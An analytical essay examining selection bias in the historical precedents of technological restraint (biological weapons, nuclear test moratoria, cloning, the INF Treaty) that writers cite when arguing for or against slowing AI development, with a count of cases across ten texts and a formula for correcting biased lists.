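# Selection Bias in the Historical Restraint Precedents Cited for AI

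## What restraint is and what its history is asked to show

An actor exercises technological restraint when it could develop, test or deploy a technology but decides not to, either temporarily or permanently. Governments have made such decisions about germ weapons and nuclear tests, and biologists have made them about their own experiments. People who write about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) study this history because if states and scientists have held back before, the companies and governments now building powerful AI systems might do so too.

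An AI developer that slows down loses ground to its competitors, and a government that slows its developers may lose ground to another country. Both would therefore want to know not only whether restraint is possible, but also whether their rivals will believe it is real and respond with restraint of their own. In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Two months earlier, after the company's chief executive had called for slower progress, a Chinese industry analyst predicted that "No company will actually slow down", as Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

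### Kinds of restraint

The definition requires both an ability and a decision, so a country without a nuclear industry does not show restraint by failing to build a bomb. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, lists many candidate cases. Some clearly qualify, such as the abandonment of radiological weapons, or "death dust", by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Others are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, because no one had thought of it. Maas distinguishes such delays from deliberate abandonment, and anyone who uses his list in an argument about AI has to do the same.

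*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" in a different sense, for a strategy in which the United States might acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI but would not use it to threaten the survival of other countries. The paper expressly sets aside the option of never building such systems. President Richard Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), contains something close to each sense. Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons to kill, a promise about use that left the American stockpile in place. He went further on biological weapons and limited the whole programme to defensive research such as immunisation, so only the biological decision was restraint in the sense of holding back from the technology itself.

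Actors also differ in how much restraint they promise. In a renunciation, the actor declares the restraint permanent, as Nixon did with biological weapons. A moratorium runs for a limited or unstated time and leaves resumption open, as when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. In a deferral, the actor promises even less, postponing one step and keeping the right to take it later. President Jimmy Carter did this in April 1978 by postponing production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast.

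These labels matter when judging whether restraint held. A state that resumes testing after renouncing it has broken a promise, but one that resumes when its moratorium runs out has not. Restraint is sincere if whoever declares it intends to keep to it as declared and is not hiding a continued programme, so a sincere moratorium can end, and a sincere deferral can end in production. Critics who count every resumption as proof of bad faith are judging moratoria as if they were renunciations.

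Restraint also varies by who else takes part. It is unilateral when one actor adopts it without waiting for anyone else, and State Department historians use that word for Nixon's decision. It is reciprocal when a rival answers with matching restraint but the two sides sign nothing. In September 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar Soviet measures eight days later. Restraint is treaty-based when the parties bind themselves by a formal agreement, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons.

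One form of restraint often leads to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed roughly such a progression in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), from a commitment his company makes alone to coordination among governments. Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention were also stages of one episode, so a list of precedents that enters them separately counts that episode twice.

### Four questions to put to a precedent

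People who cite a historical case may want it to answer any of four questions:

1. Can restraint happen at all?
2. Does it last?
3. Does a rival return it?
4. Does a rival believe it?

Claims about restraint differ a lot in the evidence they need. A single well-documented case is enough to show that restraint is possible, because it only has to refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a useful technology. It doesn't show how often that happens. To judge whether restraint lasted, one needs to know the terms set by whoever declared it, and enough time must have passed since.

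The question about a rival's response applies only where there is a rival, and many cases have none in any serious sense. A rival may reciprocate by matching the restraint, carry on as before, or exploit the restraint to gain an advantage, openly or in secret.

Belief is the hardest of the four to document because it depends on what foreign officials thought, and their archives often stay closed. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its author will uphold it, and they point out that a commitment can fall short of this in many ways. A rival may accept that the present government means what it says and still doubt its successor. It may also disagree about who is making the promise. They cite research on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of private American firms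 as an extension of the state's. A rival that sees firms this way will treat a company's restraint as the government's, and distrust it as much as it distrusts the government.

The last two questions are separate because a rival's belief that you have stopped does not determine whether it stops too. A rival that believes this may see a chance to gain an advantage, and one that doesn't may stop anyway because the programme costs too much or its generals prefer other weapons. Reciprocation is therefore weak evidence of belief, and exploitation does not prove disbelief.

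The answers can differ widely, as they do for American biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A great power therefore gave up a whole class of weapon that it had already built, and no one has found evidence that it went back. In his announcement, Nixon had also backed a British draft treaty and hoped that "other nations will follow suit". The Soviet Union formally did so, dropping its opposition to a treaty in 1971 and signing the convention in April 1972. But Moscow "decided to do essentially the opposite" of what Nixon had done, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own germ weapons programme,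 which it then ran in secret.

The evidence is unclear on whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon's announcement. For a time afterwards, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence a false story that the offensive programme continued. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the story did not affect Moscow's decision. The Soviet leadership papers obtained so far date from 1986 onwards and do not mention the story.

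The biological weapons precedent is good evidence that a superpower can renounce a weapon, but it is close to the worst available case for showing that restraint spreads by example. Because the same facts are cited for both claims, a reference to the precedent means very little unless the writer says which claim it is meant to support.

### Signals, samples and base rates

Anyone can announce restraint without intending to practise it, and rivals know this. A costly signal might persuade them, because an actor with the opposite intent would lose too much by imitating it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) describes the logic for threats, where a resolved person distinguishes herself by doing something costly that an unresolved person probably would not do. Reassurance requires an act that a government with hostile plans would be reluctant to take. A government loses rather little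 by destroying a stockpile of weapons it never means to use, but a great deal if it is planning a war with them, so onlookers can learn some information from the destruction that they could not learn from a speech.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions that carry a cost for the sender "if they back down". This definition fits public promises well but fits the destroyed stockpile less well, because the government has already borne that cost and cannot recover it by keeping its word, though the brief also goes on to include costs of this kind. Under either definition, a large cost is not enough, because observers learn nothing from an act whose cost an honest actor and a dishonest one could bear equally easily.

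A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates a probability for a new one. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. The choice of class can determine the estimate before anyone looks at the details of the cases. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that states abandoned most of them, so the base rate of restraint in that class is above one half. If the class includes only the ten states that built nuclear weapons of their own, the base rate falls to one in ten, because only South Africa has dismantled its arsenal. Both figures are correct, but they describe states at different stages. Anyone who applies one of them to AI has to say whether today's developers are more like states that were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons, or states that had already built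 them.

Selection bias arises when the chance that a case enters the sample depends on how it turned out. Suppose a researcher asks colleagues to name famous occasions on which a country gave up a weapon. They will name cases where the country did give it up, and mostly cases where it never took the weapon up again. However carefully the researcher studies these cases, and however many are gathered this way, they will reveal nothing about how often restraint succeeds, because the method of asking excluded most of the failures.

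### The charge and the counter-charge

The charge against writing on AI is that it relies on a few successes and neglects the cases in which a state reversed its restraint, or in which rivals exploited it or did not believe in it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is one example. It argues that bans or crushing regulation have stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society moved on, and opens by asking the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear power plants would be built in the United States until 2023. This is quite strong evidence that a rich country can hold back a technology for decades, but it has almost no bearing on rivals, because no adversary was trying to judge whether American electricity companies were sincere in their restraint.

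The charge is too sweeping as a description of the whole literature, because people who write about AI know at least one failure well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how AI researchers use nuclear history and finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. One such lesson is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

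Maas argues that the bias runs the other way, with failures better remembered than successes, because dangerous new weapons and collapsed arms control "loom particularly large in historical memory", while a technology that nobody built becomes a footnote or leaves no record. Even when a record survives, later readers tend to explain the restraint away by assuming that the technology was never workable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. If Maas is right, people underestimate how common restraint has been, but that would not make restraint easy for AI. Maas notes that past unilateral restraint had help from conditions that are weak or missing in AI, including a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way.

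Both complaints can be correct, though they sound like opposites, because they bear on different questions. Counting forgotten cases of restraint raises the estimate of how often restraint happens, but it can do little to show how rivals respond, since a rival cannot answer or believe a decision it never heard about. In most of the quiet cases that Maas wants counted, a committee cancels a project without publicity, so no foreign government has to decide how to respond.

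Secret exploitation distorts the record the other way, by making rivals appear to have shown restraint when they had not. A scholar compiling precedents in 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, would have had little public evidence against counting germ weapons as a success on all four questions. Fourteen years later, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and told British and American officials that the Soviet Union had been running a secret germ weapons program despite signing the convention.

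## Which precedents writers on AI cite, and for what

### Lists that show restraint is possible

The best-known list of precedents is in a footnote to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The institute wrote that society had already "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, and the footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changing DNA that children will inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

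The institute cited all four precedents to show that restraint can happen. It did not say who had paused, for how long, or whether anyone had broken the pause, and it listed no failed case. Those omissions are forgivable in a footnote that only has to show restraint is possible. But the institute wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key actors, and it gave no example of rivals checking on each other's restraint.

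*Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the Future of Life Institute newsletter announcing the letter, also had an item on two less encouraging precedents that the letter's footnote omits, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition. In these 1945 appeals, scientists from the American atomic bomb project urged their government not to use the bomb on Japan without first warning it or giving it a chance to surrender. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

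Three months before the letter, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, published a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The essay argues against people who worry about AI but treat slowing it down as a radical idea. Its ten groups of technologies include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and recreational drugs. Under medical research, Grace reports that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

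Grace says she looked for technologies that she guessed were valuable and that seemed to be advancing far more slowly than they could because people worried about safety or ethics. So she picked her cases by their outcome. Cases picked this way can show that restraint happens, but Grace concludes that slowing a technology out of caution is "commonplace". To support that, she would also have to count the valuable and worrying technologies that nobody slowed.

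She is more open about her weak cases than the institute was. She adds that maybe nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful", in which case giving them up was a small sacrifice. The only breach on her list is under human reproduction, where she mentions that someone in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it.

Grace also observes that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about many of these technologies. That is encouraging, but they aren't reciprocating each other's restraint. A government that bans cloning because its citizens find it repugnant would probably have done so whatever other countries did.

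Grace turns from history to game theory to deal with rivals who do respond to each other. In her simplest arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each player would lose ten units. On average, a player who builds alone now loses one unit and the other loses ten. If both build, each loses six, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each believes the other will do. Belief is the last of the four questions, and Grace's ten groups of technologies provide almost no evidence about it.

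Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems. In answer to people who take the advance of AI for granted, it lists cloning, germline engineering, eugenics and "advanced bioweapons" as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. It mentions no failed attempts at restraint. The list is nearly the same as the one in the pause letter, which came from an institute Aguirre co-founded.

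The claim in the bioweapons entry that humanity stopped advancing germ weapons in the 1970s is wrong, or at least badly needs qualifying. The United States stopped, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Treating humanity as a single actor hides such differences between rivals.

Aguirre considers rivals elsewhere in the paper. He expects that China and the United States would each see the other's lead in superhuman AI as a threat to its existence, and that either might try to obtain the system or destroy it. He proposes verifying the limits through security features in the hardware, so he needs a historical case in which verification worked rather than one in which a rival took a promise on trust. His list includes no case of successful verification.

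### The slowdown calls of 2025 and 2026

Some later calls for restraint don't appeal to history. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement is one sentence long and names no precedent. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei's first reason for slowing down is the speed of AI progress since roughly that summer.

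Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to show that such verification is possible in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in that treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors check.

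The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a much better precedent for AI than cloning is, because it involved two rivals who distrusted each other and had weapons to give up. It bears on whether a rival can come to believe in restraint, as well as whether restraint can happen. Anthropic acknowledged that such regimes took decades to build, that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a developer that carried on in secret might gain the lead. Scientific American called the treaty a loose model and said the company gave few specifics. Anthropic did not mention that the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it with a new missile.

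In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a reply on the Council on Foreign Relations website, Gordon Goldstein (2026) calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. Nearly all his evidence consists of Anthropic's own caveats, which he quotes. He adds no examples of failed treaties, and he doesn't mention the end of the INF Treaty either.

Goldstein's own argument is about the present: he points out that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, and he argues that a global pause is unachievable without China. He also thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. This implies that Chinese restraint would be insincere, but he cites no precedent for that. He doesn't oppose restraint, though, and thinks a collective effort is worth attempting even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

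The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control, as the Cold War superpowers did over nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and to create a non-proliferation regime for the most dangerous models. He cites these precedents to show that rivals can agree on limits. He admits that the Cold War agreements came late and were fragile, and that nuclear non-proliferation is now at risk of unraveling.

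By Ferguson's account, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. This precedent suggests that China, which is behind in AI, would also wait. Ferguson instead concludes that China needs to negotiate now, because being behind leaves it open to a pre-emptive American attack. He contrasts Harry Truman's government, which showed restraint while it alone had the atomic bomb, with today's leaders, who in his view show far less. He may be right about that, but if Beijing doubts that Washington can restrain itself, it also has reason to doubt Washington's promises in a negotiation.

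Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". The bans on cloning and eugenics don't help show whether China would believe a pause was serious.

### What scholars do with nuclear history

The scholarly literature gives little support to the charge that writers on AI neglect failure. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", and followed up reference lists. The 43 works she kept are mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. She excluded works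 that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

Hatz sorts works that cite precedents for AI into four groups by problem area. The first covers the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. The second covers international security and strategy, and the third covers international institutions and agreements. The fourth, which is the most optimistic, draws on nuclear power and other risky industries for lessons about domestic safety regulation.

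Her central finding is that nuclear history can be useful to these scholars even where AI is very different. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, and they use the radical proposals of the 1940s to make radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. They also use it to learn what not to do, as with the failed Baruch Plan. In a 2022 study, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Many scholars who discuss an international agency for AI dwell on the International Atomic Energy Agency's trouble with enforcement.

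In 2015, Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best. She therefore already knew about doubtful cases when she compiled the longest list of successes in 2022, but she had a different purpose then.

Some of these works compare a failure with a success, which is more informative than a list of either. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) compare the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. One pair of cases can't prove this, but it suggests a condition to look for. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), who studied the Baruch Plan in detail, warn that generalising from a single case is difficult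 and that the historical record has biases.

Hatz's review weakens the charge of selection bias but doesn't refute it. She doesn't report how many of the 43 works rely on failures. The review is good evidence about careful writers but very little evidence about others, because her rules excluded works that mention a nuclear case only in passing, and those mentions are what critics of the popular lists complain about.

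The failures cited in this literature also tend to be proposals for restraint that never took effect. The Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan before the United States had given anything up, so the case shows how a rival may distrust a proposal. With germ weapons, one side stopped and the other exploited it, but the review mentions them only by including the Biological Weapons Convention in a list of treaties.

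*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer's report for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases without regard to how they turned out, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how society had governed them. He defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of the existing controls.

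Vermeer's cases had mixed results. He counts the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which led to the Asilomar conference, as a success, and nuclear governance as partly successful. He treats encryption as a cautionary tale. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, which probably limited its spread, but determined users got it anyway, American software firms lost business, and the weakened standards left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. He counts germline editing as a failure because a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, in violation of Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known and not stopped him.

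The pause letter presents germline editing as something society paused, Grace as restraint with one punished breach, and Vermeer as a failure. They don't disagree about the facts. Restraint has mostly held if the test is whether clinics around the world are producing edited children, but it failed if the test is whether the rules stopped the first person determined to break them. The second test should matter more to anyone who fears that a single reckless AI developer could do irreversible harm, and they should be cautious about citing germline editing as reassurance.

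### The opponents' cases

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold the United States to the agreement. They cite three precedents, all failures, to show how rivals treat restraint, a question the popular lists avoid.

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. They report that the other powers knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to respond. This supports their argument about political will, but not their separate argument that nobody could verify an AI agreement, because the other powers knew about the violations. Versailles is also a poor example of restraint, because the victors imposed the limits on a defeated country that had strong reasons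 to escape them.

The Soviet example is more relevant. Dodge and Hochberg describe Moscow's record of compliance with arms control as extremely poor, and argue that a country that cheated on a treaty could learn more about the weapons covered by the treaty than a country that complied. Such secret cheating did happen, most clearly with biological weapons. But Dodge and Hochberg name no specific Soviet violation, and they leave out the agreements that worked for a time, such as the INF Treaty, under which American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy missiles.

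Their remaining case is Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this example.) Their warning about technology with both civilian and military uses is reasonable, but Atoms for Peace was a programme for spreading a technology, so it can hardly show that holding one back fails. Vermeer agrees that the initiative probably sped up proliferation, but adds that it also produced important parts of the system that now restrains proliferation.

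People who want to race to build advanced AI favour the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". This choice of precedent also reflects selection, because the Manhattan Project is the most famous example of a side winning a technological race, and the German programme it set out to beat never came close to producing a bomb.

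### A count of the cases

The table below is an original, illustrative count of the historical cases that ten texts use to argue about restraint or control. The texts are prominent or useful for contrast, not a random sample, so the totals describe only these ten. The count follows each writer's own verdict on a case, and "success" means that the restraint held, whether or not it did any good. The rows for Boudreaux and colleagues and for Zaidi and Dafoe rely on Hatz's summaries.

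| Text | Cases cited | Successes | Failures | Mixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | 4 | 0 | 0 | Restraint can happen |
| Grace | Ten groups, from medical research to geoengineering | 10 | 0 | 0 | Restraint is ordinary |
| Aguirre | Cloning, germline engineering, eugenics, advanced bioweapons | 4 | 0 | 0 | Restraint can happen |
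| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Anthropic | INF Treaty | 1 | 0 | 0 | Rivals can verify restraint |
| Ferguson | Truman's restraint, Cold War arms control, non-proliferation | 1 | 0 | 2 | Rivals can agree on limits |
| Vermeer | Recombinant DNA, encryption, germline editing, nuclear technology | 1 | 2 | 1 | What makes governance work |
| Boudreaux and colleagues | Baruch Plan, non-proliferation treaty | 1 | 1 | 0 | When rivals will agree |
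| Zaidi and Dafoe | Baruch Plan | 0 | 1 | 0 | Why international control failed |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Versailles, Soviet arms control, Atoms for Peace | 0 | 3 | 0 | Rivals cheat |

The ten texts contain 22 successes, seven failures and three mixed cases. The apparent bias towards success comes from the pause letter, Grace and Aguirre, which supply 18 of the 22 successes. Many of those 18 are repeats, and cloning and germline modification appear in all three texts. In the other seven texts, failures outnumber successes by seven to four.

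The charge of selection bias holds against the popular lists of precedents, but not against the scholars, who often study failures and sometimes compare them with successes. The bias in the popular lists matters because far more people sign open letters than read studies of the Baruch Plan. Still, when a writer claims only that restraint is possible, such a list is more incomplete than wrong.

The problem of selection bias applies more strongly to Dodge and Hochberg than to the pause letter. They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". Three failures that they chose themselves cannot support such a probability estimate, just as Grace's ten successes cannot show that restraint is common.

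Even the more balanced texts don't discuss how a rival interpreted a state's decision to stop first, on its own. None of the 32 entries in the table describes such a case, and none names Nixon's decision on germ weapons, the 1958 nuclear test moratorium or Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb. An AI developer deciding whether to pause first would learn more from these three cases than from the ban on cloning.

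## How a list of precedents becomes biased, in either direction

Most attempts at restraint never reach a list like the ones counted above. Suppose a defence ministry studies a new weapon, concludes that it would work, and drops it because ministers think it too dangerous. An essay about AI can cite that decision only if there is a record to find, and the ministry may keep its papers secret or shred them. A historian then has to find the papers and think them worth a chapter, which is unlikely for a weapon that was never built. Decades later, a writer on AI has to know of the case and have a use for it. The writer also has to decide whether it was a success, and people can disagree about that even when they have the same facts, as the pause letter and Vermeer did over germline editing.

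A broken moratorium leaves a much clearer record. When a government resumes nuclear testing, seismographs detect the explosions, newspapers report them, and historians write about the crisis that follows. An essay in favour of a pause may still omit the episode, because the author has little reason to mention it.

A list of precedents becomes biased when a success is more likely than a failure to make the list, or the reverse. A list that keeps one in ten of each will have roughly the same share of successes as the full set of attempts. But even the full set would lean towards the easy cases, because governments more readily give up weapons they think they can do without.

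### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call the most common version of this mistake "selection on the dependent variable". The dependent variable is the outcome a researcher wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from research on economic development. Scholars wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so fast, so they studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had kept workers and their unions under tight control during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

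Scholars who credited labour repression for growth in five successful developing countries had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using American government reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed labour. Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7 per cent, and countries that repressed labour more grew slightly more slowly.

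Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba take a stricter view in their widely used 1994 textbook. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, quote its claim that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it. They think this is too strong, but they also doubt Geddes's demonstration. Keeping only the cases with high scores on the outcome should usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. In their invented example, it cuts the slope from 0.77 to 0.18. Geddes found the reverse, a strong correlation among fast growers that vanished in the wider set. Collier and Mahoney suspect that repression may work differently in different kinds of economy, and that she misclassified Chile and Argentina. They may well be right about her East Asian comparison, but the scholars who looked only at five successes still could not tell a cause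 of growth from something common among developing countries.

Selection on the outcome can also make a policy look worse than it is. Collier and Mahoney describe a dispute over deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's large study of American deterrence dealt almost entirely with crises, which begin only once deterrence has started to fail. When a threat works, historians have no crisis to study. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that hundreds of pages of failures would overwhelm a reader's judgement of how well deterrence works. George and Smoke replied that they wanted to explain why deterrence fails in different ways. A sample of failures is reasonable for that purpose, but terrible for estimating how often deterrence fails. Cases of quiet restraint are as easy to overlook as the attacks that deterrence prevents.

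### The arithmetic of a biased list

The effect on the apparent success rate is simple to calculate. Let p be the share of all attempts at restraint that succeed. Let s be the chance that writers cite any given success, and f the chance that they cite any given failure. On average, the share of successes among the cited cases is:

cited success share = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The top of the fraction is the successes that reach the list. The bottom is everything that reaches it, successes and failures together.

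If 10 of 40 attempts succeed, p is 0.25. Two groups of writers could describe these cases accurately and still present very different success rates, depending on which cases they cite. Writers who favour restraint might cite 80 per cent of the successes (s = 0.8) and 20 per cent of the failures (f = 0.2). Their list would contain eight successes and six failures, a success rate of 57 per cent. Writers who oppose restraint might cite 10 per cent of the successes (s = 0.1) and half of the failures (f = 0.5). Their list would contain one success and 15 failures, a success rate of 6 per cent.

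Anyone who knew s and f could undo the bias. Writing c for the cited success share and solving for p gives:

p = c·f / (c·f + (1 − c)·s)

With c = 8/14, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the formula gives 0.25, the true share of successes. The 40 attempts contain one success for every three failures. Writers who cite successes four times as readily as failures multiply those odds by four, so their list has four successes for every three failures. The correction therefore depends only on the ratio of s to f, and dividing the odds on the list by that ratio gives the true odds.

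The ten texts counted above contain 22 successes and seven failures, leaving out the mixed cases. If writers were four times as likely to cite a success as a failure, the true success rate would be about 44 per cent. If they were five times as likely to cite a failure, it would be about 94 per cent. Neither figure is very reliable, because many of the 22 are repeats, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed citation ratio. The four successes in the pause letter can't be corrected this way. If the letter would never have cited a failure, its list would look the same whether restraint usually works or hardly ever does.

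The values of s and f are very hard to know. Measuring s would mean counting all the successes, including those that left no record, and then finding out how many of them writers cite. Someone who had counted all the successes and all the failures could calculate the true rate directly, without the formula.

Each of these chances is also a product of several others. Suppose archives preserve half of all successes, historians write about half of those, and writers on AI cite 40 per cent of what the historians describe. Then s is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. A survey of how writers on AI use the published histories would reveal only the 40 per cent. Even if that figure were the same for failures, the list would still be badly biased if archives had preserved or historians had described a much larger share of the failures. The ratio also differs between groups of writers, as it does between the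 popular lists and the scholars.

### Restraint that left few traces

Maas complains that cases of restraint are forgotten, which in the formula means that s is lower than f. To recover some of the missing cases, Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI.

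Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog gives several examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a computer network that Maas calls an early internet. The United States abandoned Project Westford, an attempt to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Many readers will not have heard of most of these projects, which is some evidence for Maas's argument.

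Maas also complained that later readers assume, sometimes wrongly, that an abandoned technology never worked. According to Maas, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Someone who knew only that England lacked such mills might look for an engineering explanation.

A list of 160 candidates is reason to doubt that restraint is vanishingly rare. But it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Maas, like Grace, chose the cases by their outcome. Maas also says that many of the cases need much more analysis. Many concern only one or two countries. Few people doubt that a government can slow a technology within its own borders, but it is harder to establish whether the technology arrived later worldwide, which matters more for AI.

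### Technologies that somebody had reason to want

AI Impacts has taken a narrower approach, looking for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that Jeffrey Heninger has investigated for the group: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials.

The geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, climate scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by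 2009 more than 50 papers appeared each year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither went ahead. Heninger attributes this to opposition from most climate scientists, which makes funding scarce, and to environmental groups that campaigned against particular experiments.

AI Impacts estimates that some countries accept a net loss of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, to resist nuclear power. In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which gives an answer much sooner than waiting for them to catch it. AI Impacts estimates that quicker use of such trials could have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by a few months. But researchers have run them for dozens of diseases, so ethical concerns have slowed the practice without stopping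 it. Such partial restraint is hard to classify in a list that sorts precedents only into successes and failures.

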